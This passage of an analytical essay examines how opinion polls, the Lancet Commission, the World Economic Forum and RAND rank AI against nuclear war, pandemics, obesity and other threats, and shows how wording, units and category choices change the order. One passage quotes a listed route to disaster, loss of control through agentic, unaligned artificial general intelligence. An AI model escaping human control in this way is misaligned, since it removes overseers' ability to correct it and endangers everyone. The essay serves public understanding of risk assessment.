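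AI can rank much higher when the harm is short of extinction. In a July 2025 survey by the Australian National University, described in the university's ANU Reporter, Australians rated AI among the leading threats to national security, along with economic crisis and disinformation. This is compatible with AI ranking low among extinction risks, because AI could badly damage a country without killing everyone.

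### Polls about AI alone

Most recent polls about extinction ask only about AI. Android Central (2025) describes one that Yahoo and YouGov ran from 23 to 27 October 2025, in which most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 64% thought the same of AI being able to perform any intellectual task a human can. At least a quarter must therefore have called both predictions likely. The two don't strictly contradict each other, but they are in some tension, and people may find many predictions plausible when each appears on its own.

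Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 American adults that ran from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The poll took place just after an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on American AI companies to slow down together.

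The warnings may well have raised the figure, but the poll had no earlier round with the same wording to compare it with. Other results from 2026 show how much the wording matters:

- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27% said humanity was *likely* to go extinct because of AI, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports.
- In Politico's September poll, 63% saw at least a *moderate risk*.
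- In a poll that International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) covered on 2 October, nearly three-quarters feared that AI *could threaten* human survival.

A graph of these results would show fear of AI almost tripling in four months, even if some people's views had not changed. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably call it a moderate risk, deny that it is likely and agree that AI could threaten human survival. That person would count as unworried in June and worried in September.

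The rise was smaller where the wording stayed the same. The Australian pollster Roy Morgan asked in 2023 and again in October 2025 whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. The share who said yes rose from 20% to 25%.

Polls that ask only about AI cannot rank it against other threats, however high the number. Politico's respondents might have been even more likely to see a moderate risk from nuclear war, and frightening news about AI could make people more anxious about other threats too. The September 2025 list poll came a year before the warnings, so we can't tell from it whether AI has since moved up. A rise as large as Britain's 10 points in 2022–23 would bring AI's American shares from 2025 to between 22% and 26%, roughly level with asteroids and pandemics and still far behind nuclear war.

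People who fear extinction from AI don't necessarily treat it as urgent. In the poll that Jain reports, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% of voters both thought AI likely to end humanity and named it as a top issue, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not name it. By these rounded figures, roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction named AI, hardly more than the one in 18 among other voters.

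### "Alongside" pandemics and nuclear war

Several pollsters have asked whether people agree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. The answers vary widely:

| Sample | Agreed |
|---|---|
| 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% |
| 2,407 American adults, June 2023 | 59% |
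| 1,001 American voters, July 2023 | 70% |
| Australian adults, early 2024 | 80% |
| 89 people before a Harvard event on AI extinction, March 2026 | 93% |
| The same 89 people afterwards | 96% |

The June 2023 figure comes from Rethink Priorities and the Australian one from Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024), in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*. Kestin and Soares report the other four. The Harvard event drew an unusual audience. Some of the gap between the two American polls of 2023 could come from their different answer options. Rethink Priorities let people stay neutral, and 12% did. Among those who took a side, 69% agreed, almost the same as in the July poll.

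Agreement with the statement resembles a rating. It shows that someone thinks AI meets their standard for a global priority, and all three threats can meet it. A person who thinks nuclear war is 100 times as likely as an AI disaster can agree with the statement, and so can a person who thinks the reverse. In April 2023, only 4% of Americans chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, yet less than two months later 59% agreed with the statement. The Australian survey also asked about causes of extinction, and respondents ranked AI third, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of pandemics and asteroids.

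"Alongside" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests it could mean that AI matters as much as pandemics and nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it should have some place among the risks governments work on. Noetel and colleagues paraphrase the word as "on par with", the strongest reading. A respondent who had the weakest reading in mind would have agreed to much less.

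To find out why people reject the statement, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities were more important, 23% that AI would not cause extinction and 22% that AI was not a threat yet. Many objected to the comparison itself, with answers such as "It's not nuclear war bad" and "Not sure the risks are all equivalent". These people may still want governments to reduce the risk from AI. Their disagreement is closer to a comparative judgment than most people's agreement is, because they at least rate AI as the smaller danger.

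Young people's answers show that agreement with the statement can be a misleading measure of fear, because people can fear AI more than their elders do and still give it lower priority. Americans under 30 were the most concerned about AI in YouGov's 2023 poll, and in August 2025 they chose it as a likely cause of extinction about twice as often as people over 64. Yet Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement with the statement among those aged 18 to 24. Younger people who disagreed were also more likely than older ones to say that other problems should come first (43% against 28%), and climate change was a common example.

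## Rankings by institutions: the Lancet Commission, the World Economic Forum and RAND

Opinion polls usually let respondents decide what makes a threat serious. Institutions more often choose a measure and apply it to every threat they rank. This makes their rankings easier to check, but the choice of measure can determine much of the order.

### Obesity above AI, and AI above obesity

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published its report in October 2026, four years after the medical journal *The Lancet* announced the Commission. Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, chaired it together. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) reports that the Commission examined hundreds of possible threats.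 It kept the 17 that most endanger health between 2025 and 2100 and that governments, funders and industry could realistically reduce.

The Commission measured harm in *disability-adjusted life-years*, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = years lost to early death + years lived with illness or disability, weighted by severity.

For scale, Kanem said that COVID-19 had cost roughly 500 million. For each threat, the Commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one. As World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains, the threat's score is the difference between the two in expected DALYs. A threat therefore scores high if policy could prevent a lot of harm, and a terrible threat that nobody could do anything about would score zero. These are some of the scores:

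| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

The scores for AI and nuclear conflict reflect how unlikely those disasters are. AI ranks fourth at best, since some of the 11 threats missing from the table may also score above 10.4 billion.

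But the Commission also drew a pyramid of threats, with only AI and nuclear conflict in the top tier. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that the Commission judged only these two to have "extinction potential" this century. The other 15 threats, including obesity, form the tier below. So the Commission used the worst case to choose the top tier, but used expected losses to compare the size of threats.

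Journalists described the same report fairly but drew opposite conclusions from it. Euronews' *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026) led with extinction, while Stoppel (2026), in *Die größten Gefahren für die Menschheit*, reported that the Commission considered quite different threats even more consequential than AI and nuclear war.

The two orders differ so much partly because of the unit of measurement. DALYs count the health that people lose, so a birth that never happens adds nothing to the total. For example, the Commission expects better education to reduce the world's burden of disease partly by slowing population growth. Extinction would prevent all later births, and DALYs don't count that as a loss either. Anyone who cares about future generations will therefore think the score for AI is too low, even if they accept the Commission's view of how likely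 an AI disaster is.

### Borrowed probabilities

The Commission had no past AI disasters to model. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that it relied on expert opinion and superforecasters, and that its report gives two probabilities for human extinction from AI by 2100: 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists. Both figures come from the 2022 tournament, which the report doesn't name, and not from the Commission itself. At the launch, Kanem said only that the risk was "non-zero", and Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, notes that the Commission called its conclusion about AI and nuclear war "tenuous".

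AI is at the top of both the tournament's extinction ranking and the Lancet pyramid, but the two rest on largely the same evidence, so the second does little to confirm the first. The forecasts were also four years old when the Commission published them, and they predate ChatGPT.

The label "malicious AI" is misleading too. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI in general. The Commission's list of routes to disaster, which Cribb quotes, includes "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", which could happen without anyone being malicious. A government that read only the label might prepare for terrorists and neglect accidents.

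A rough calculation shows how much AI's score could depend on whose probability the Commission used. The Commission estimates that preventing nuclear conflict would avoid 133 million expected deaths as well as the 9.35 billion DALYs, or about 70 DALYs per death. At that rate, the death of 9 billion people would cost about 630 billion DALYs. If policy could remove the whole risk, and if we ignore AI disasters that leave survivors, the avoidable loss is

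630 billion × P(extinction from AI by 2100).

| Probability | Whose | Avoidable DALYs | Position among the scores above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.5 billion | Just above climate change |
| 3% | AI experts, 2022 | 19 billion | Between obesity and education |
| 10% | Evan Hubinger, 2026 | 63 billion | Far above obesity |

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 10% within a decade, so the last row is conservative. AI overtakes obesity once the probability passes about 3.7%, only slightly above the tournament's expert median. The Commission's score of 10.4 billion falls between the first two rows. The score for obesity, by contrast, is based on decades of health records, and no plausible dispute about them would change it 25-fold.

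The Commission's interest in AI is also recent. IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), which announced the project, lists pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug-resistant infections. It doesn't list AI, though it allows for other threats that might emerge. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, which summarises an interview Murray gave before the launch, still calls the malicious use of AI a "wildcard".

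### What the Commission left out

The Commission judged that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory cause extinction, but dropped them as too improbable before 2100. This seems consistent with its treatment of AI. The tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction from all non-human causes at 0.0043%, which corresponds to about 27 million DALYs by the calculation above. That is far below the Commission's threshold of a billion DALYs for major threats, and about a hundredth of the figure for AI based on the superforecasters' probability.

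The Commission's exclusion of mirror life is harder to defend. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses, and some biologists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. The Commission left them out because nobody has made one and it is too early to quantify the danger. But artificial general intelligence that escapes human control doesn't exist yet either, and its danger is no easier to quantify. Forecasters had already published probabilities for AI, and AI companies are spending heavily to build more general systems, while many of the scientists who could make mirror life want a ban on it. These are reasons to pay attention to AI first, but they don't show that mirror life is less dangerous.

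The Commission was stricter about evidence for climate change than for AI. Its climate estimate of 1.89 billion DALYs is the difference in harm between warming of about 1.8°C and 4.4°C, and it includes only direct harms that researchers can measure now, such as those from heat and air pollution. It omits displacement, drought and effects on mental health, so the true figure is probably higher. A similar rule for AI would have removed nearly everything from AI's score. The gap between AI and climate change therefore partly reflects how much guesswork the Commission allowed for each.

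The deadline also affects how climate change ranks. According to Cribb, the Commission regards climate change as an extinction risk for later centuries, so it might join AI and nuclear conflict in the top tier if the deadline were 2300 instead of 2100.

### Where an AI-designed pathogen belongs

The Commission lists "naturally occurring pandemics" as one entry and counts biological weapons that people create with AI under malicious AI. This is reasonable, but it would also be reasonable to count these weapons under pandemics, since the deaths would come from disease.

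Suppose that 5 billion of AI's 10.4 billion DALYs come from AI-designed pathogens, and that natural pandemics score 6 billion. (Only the 10.4 billion is the Commission's figure.) The order then depends on where the pathogens go:

| AI-designed pathogens count under | AI | Pandemics | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10.4 billion | 6 billion | AI |
| Pandemics | 5.4 billion | 11 billion | Pandemics |
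| Both | 10.4 billion | 11 billion | Pandemics |

More generally, let *A* be the score for AI, *P* the lower score for pandemics, and *b* the part of *A* that comes from AI-designed pathogens. Moving *b* reverses the order if

*A* − *b* < *P* + *b*, or *b* > (*A* − *P*)/2.

Moving the scenario lowers one total and raises the other, so it only needs to be worth more than half the gap. In the example, anything above 2.2 billion is enough.

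The same test applies to the tournament's extinction forecasts. The AI experts gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction, and the biorisk experts gave pathogens 1.01%. If a third of the AI experts' figure came from AI-designed pathogens, and the biorisk experts hadn't already counted these, moving that third to the pathogen figure would rank pathogens first. For the superforecasters, who gave 0.38% and 0.012%, the share would have to be about 48%. A third is easy to imagine, since engineered disease is one of the most commonly suggested ways for an AI to kill everyone.

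The Commission could have counted engineered pandemics under both AI and disease, which would have suited its measure best. Each score is meant to show how much harm a set of policies could prevent, and either tighter control of AI or better defences against disease might prevent the same attack. The Commission already accepts such overlaps. It lists obesity and high blood pressure separately, though the first often causes the second, and Dockrill notes that readers therefore can't add the scores together.

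Obesity's first place also depends on how the categories were drawn, because the entry combines high body weight with poor diet and lack of exercise. Separate entries might have ranked lower, an effect similar to the partition dependence described earlier.

### The World Economic Forum's severity scores

The World Economic Forum ranks risks by survey. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January, more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society rated the severity of 33 risks from 1 (low) to 7 (high). They rated each risk twice, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum then ranked the risks by average score.

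*Severity* here means the likely impact on the world's population, economy or environment. The entry for AI is "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which covers harm to individuals, businesses, ecosystems and economies, so two people can both give it a 7 even if one expects AI to put accountants out of work and the other expects it to kill everyone.

| Edition | AI's rank over two years | AI's rank over ten years |
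|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 6 |
| 2025 | 31 | 6 |
| 2026 | 30 | 5 |

AI's position hardly changes from year to year, but it rises by about 25 places when the forecast period lengthens from two years to ten. In the 2026 edition no other risk rose as far. This rise makes sense and matches the tournament, where AI overtook nuclear weapons as the deadline moved back. The year-to-year stability is less impressive than it looks, since the Forum recruits respondents from much the same circles every year. It is also a little surprising, because AI improved enormously between the first and last of these surveys, and one might have expected people who were watching closely to move it up the two-year list.

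AI would probably rank higher over two years if the Forum drew its categories differently. Misinformation came second on the 2026 two-year list, and people now produce much of it with AI. HIFA's *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (2026) quotes a different Lancet Commission, which cites the Forum for the claim that false information is a greater short-term threat than extreme weather or armed conflict between states. Cyberattacks, another risk that AI increases, also have their own entry. Before the 2024 edition, AI shared an entry with other new technologies, such as biotechnology and quantum computing.

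The word "likely" in "likely impact" is also ambiguous. Respondents may rate how bad a risk would be if it happened, or they may give it a lower rating because they think it improbable. Until the early 2020s the Forum asked about likelihood and impact separately, and the two answers could be very different. In the 2019 edition, respondents ranked weapons of mass destruction first for impact but outside the top ten for likelihood. A single severity score doesn't show whether AI ranks 30th on the two-year horizon because respondents expect little harm or because they think great harm is possible but improbable.

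### RAND's six hazards

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an assessment of dangers that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Henry Willis and colleagues, 2024) covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, nuclear war and AI.

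The RAND team considered the quality of the evidence for each hazard as well as its likelihood and consequences. AI, unlike asteroids and eruptions, has no past record to check an estimate against. It is also changing quickly, so even a good record of today's systems might be of little use for judging those of the 2030s.

Another reason Willis and colleagues treated AI differently is that they thought much of its danger came through other hazards. AI could make nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, for example, as well as destabilise societies or leave people disempowered. This makes it difficult to rank. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nuclear war and pandemics would each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe without AI, and that AI raises each chance to 1.5%. AI's share of the risk is zero if we classify catastrophes by what kills people, but it adds about one percentage point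 of risk in total, as much as either of the other hazards would pose without it.

In a later RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon (2025) examined three ways in which AI might kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and the deliberate release of gases that would overheat the planet. They thought extinction would be extremely hard to bring about, but could not rule it out. The three scenarios overlap so much with other risks that a ranking could just as well list them under nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with no separate entry for AI.

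The 2024 assessment recommends detailed plans for hazards with good enough evidence, and strategies that governments can adapt as they learn more for hazards whose uncertainty may never go away. This avoids the false precision of putting a guess about AI next to a calculation about asteroids. But an official with money for only one programme still has to decide which danger comes first, and can't do that from a description of the evidence alone.

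### Ranking risks by deliberation

Willis had earlier worked on a method for that kind of decision. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it for government agencies that have to set priorities among many unlike risks and explain them to the public. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, describe five steps:

1. Define the risks and sort them into categories.
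2. Choose the attributes that matter. These include expected deaths and injuries, but also features from the psychometric studies, such as how well scientists understand a risk and how far people can control their own exposure.
3. Describe every risk in terms of those attributes, on summary sheets with the same layout.
4. Choose participants and have them rank the risks, first alone and then in small groups.
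5. Report the rankings together with the reasons and disagreements behind them.

In the fourth step, participants rank the risks in two ways, so that one ranking can be checked against the other. In the *holistic* ranking, they read the sheets and put the risks in order. In the *multiattribute* ranking, they say how important each attribute is, and the researchers calculate the order from a weighted sum like the one Fischhoff used for energy technologies. If the two rankings differ, participants can look for the reason and revise either one. They might find that a vivid description had swayed them, or that they had forgotten to give weight to something they care about.

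The researchers tested the method on an imaginary school, Centerville Middle School, whose pupils faced risks such as school bus accidents, infectious diseases and lightning. In a companion paper, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) report a study with 218 risk managers. The holistic and multiattribute rankings were reasonably consistent with each other, for both individuals and groups. Different groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most, and participants were satisfied with the results. Consistency and agreement were lower for one set of risks the researchers called "high-variance".

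These results are better than those of most surveys described so far, and they suggest that people who receive the same information and have time to discuss it can produce stable rankings of unlike risks. But much of that stability depended on the information sheets, which gave everyone the same estimates of how many pupils each risk would kill or injure. A sheet on AI would also need an estimate of expected deaths, and its writer could defend nearly any number from almost zero to hundreds of millions. Ten groups might agree closely after reading one writer's sheet, then all change their rankings after reading another's. The method can show what people value and whether they apply those values consistently, but it can't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is.

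Deliberation would still help with some of the problems above. In the first step, participants must decide openly which risk category AI-designed pathogens belong in, and in the second they must discuss whether extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths it would cause. The Lancet Commission's readers have to infer its answers to both questions.

### The same facts in three orders

Take three threats with these invented figures:

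| Threat | Probability by 2100 | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Share that policy could prevent | Avoidable deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic illness | 100% | 100 million | 100 million | 20% | 20 million |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 1 billion | 50 million | 80% | 40 million |
| AI | 0.5% | 8 billion | 40 million | 60% | 24 million |

Chronic illness ranks first by expected deaths, AI by the worst case, and nuclear war by avoidable deaths. If an institution instead asked people how concerned they are, it could get any of these three rankings or a fourth, depending on how strongly people respond to large numbers and to dread. The figures for AI are the same in each ranking, so an institution could largely predict AI's rank from its choice of measure, before consulting any AI experts.

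Each of these measures has a legitimate use. A health ministry with a fixed budget has good reason to look at avoidable deaths, as does a government deciding whether to build shelters or store food to look at the worst case. Avoidable deaths seems the most practical measure, but it also needs the most information. To calculate it, an institution has to know how much of the risk its policies would remove, and for AI this is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. AI would tie with nuclear war for first place if policy could prevent all the expected deaths from AI in the table, but would come last if policy could prevent only 40% of them.
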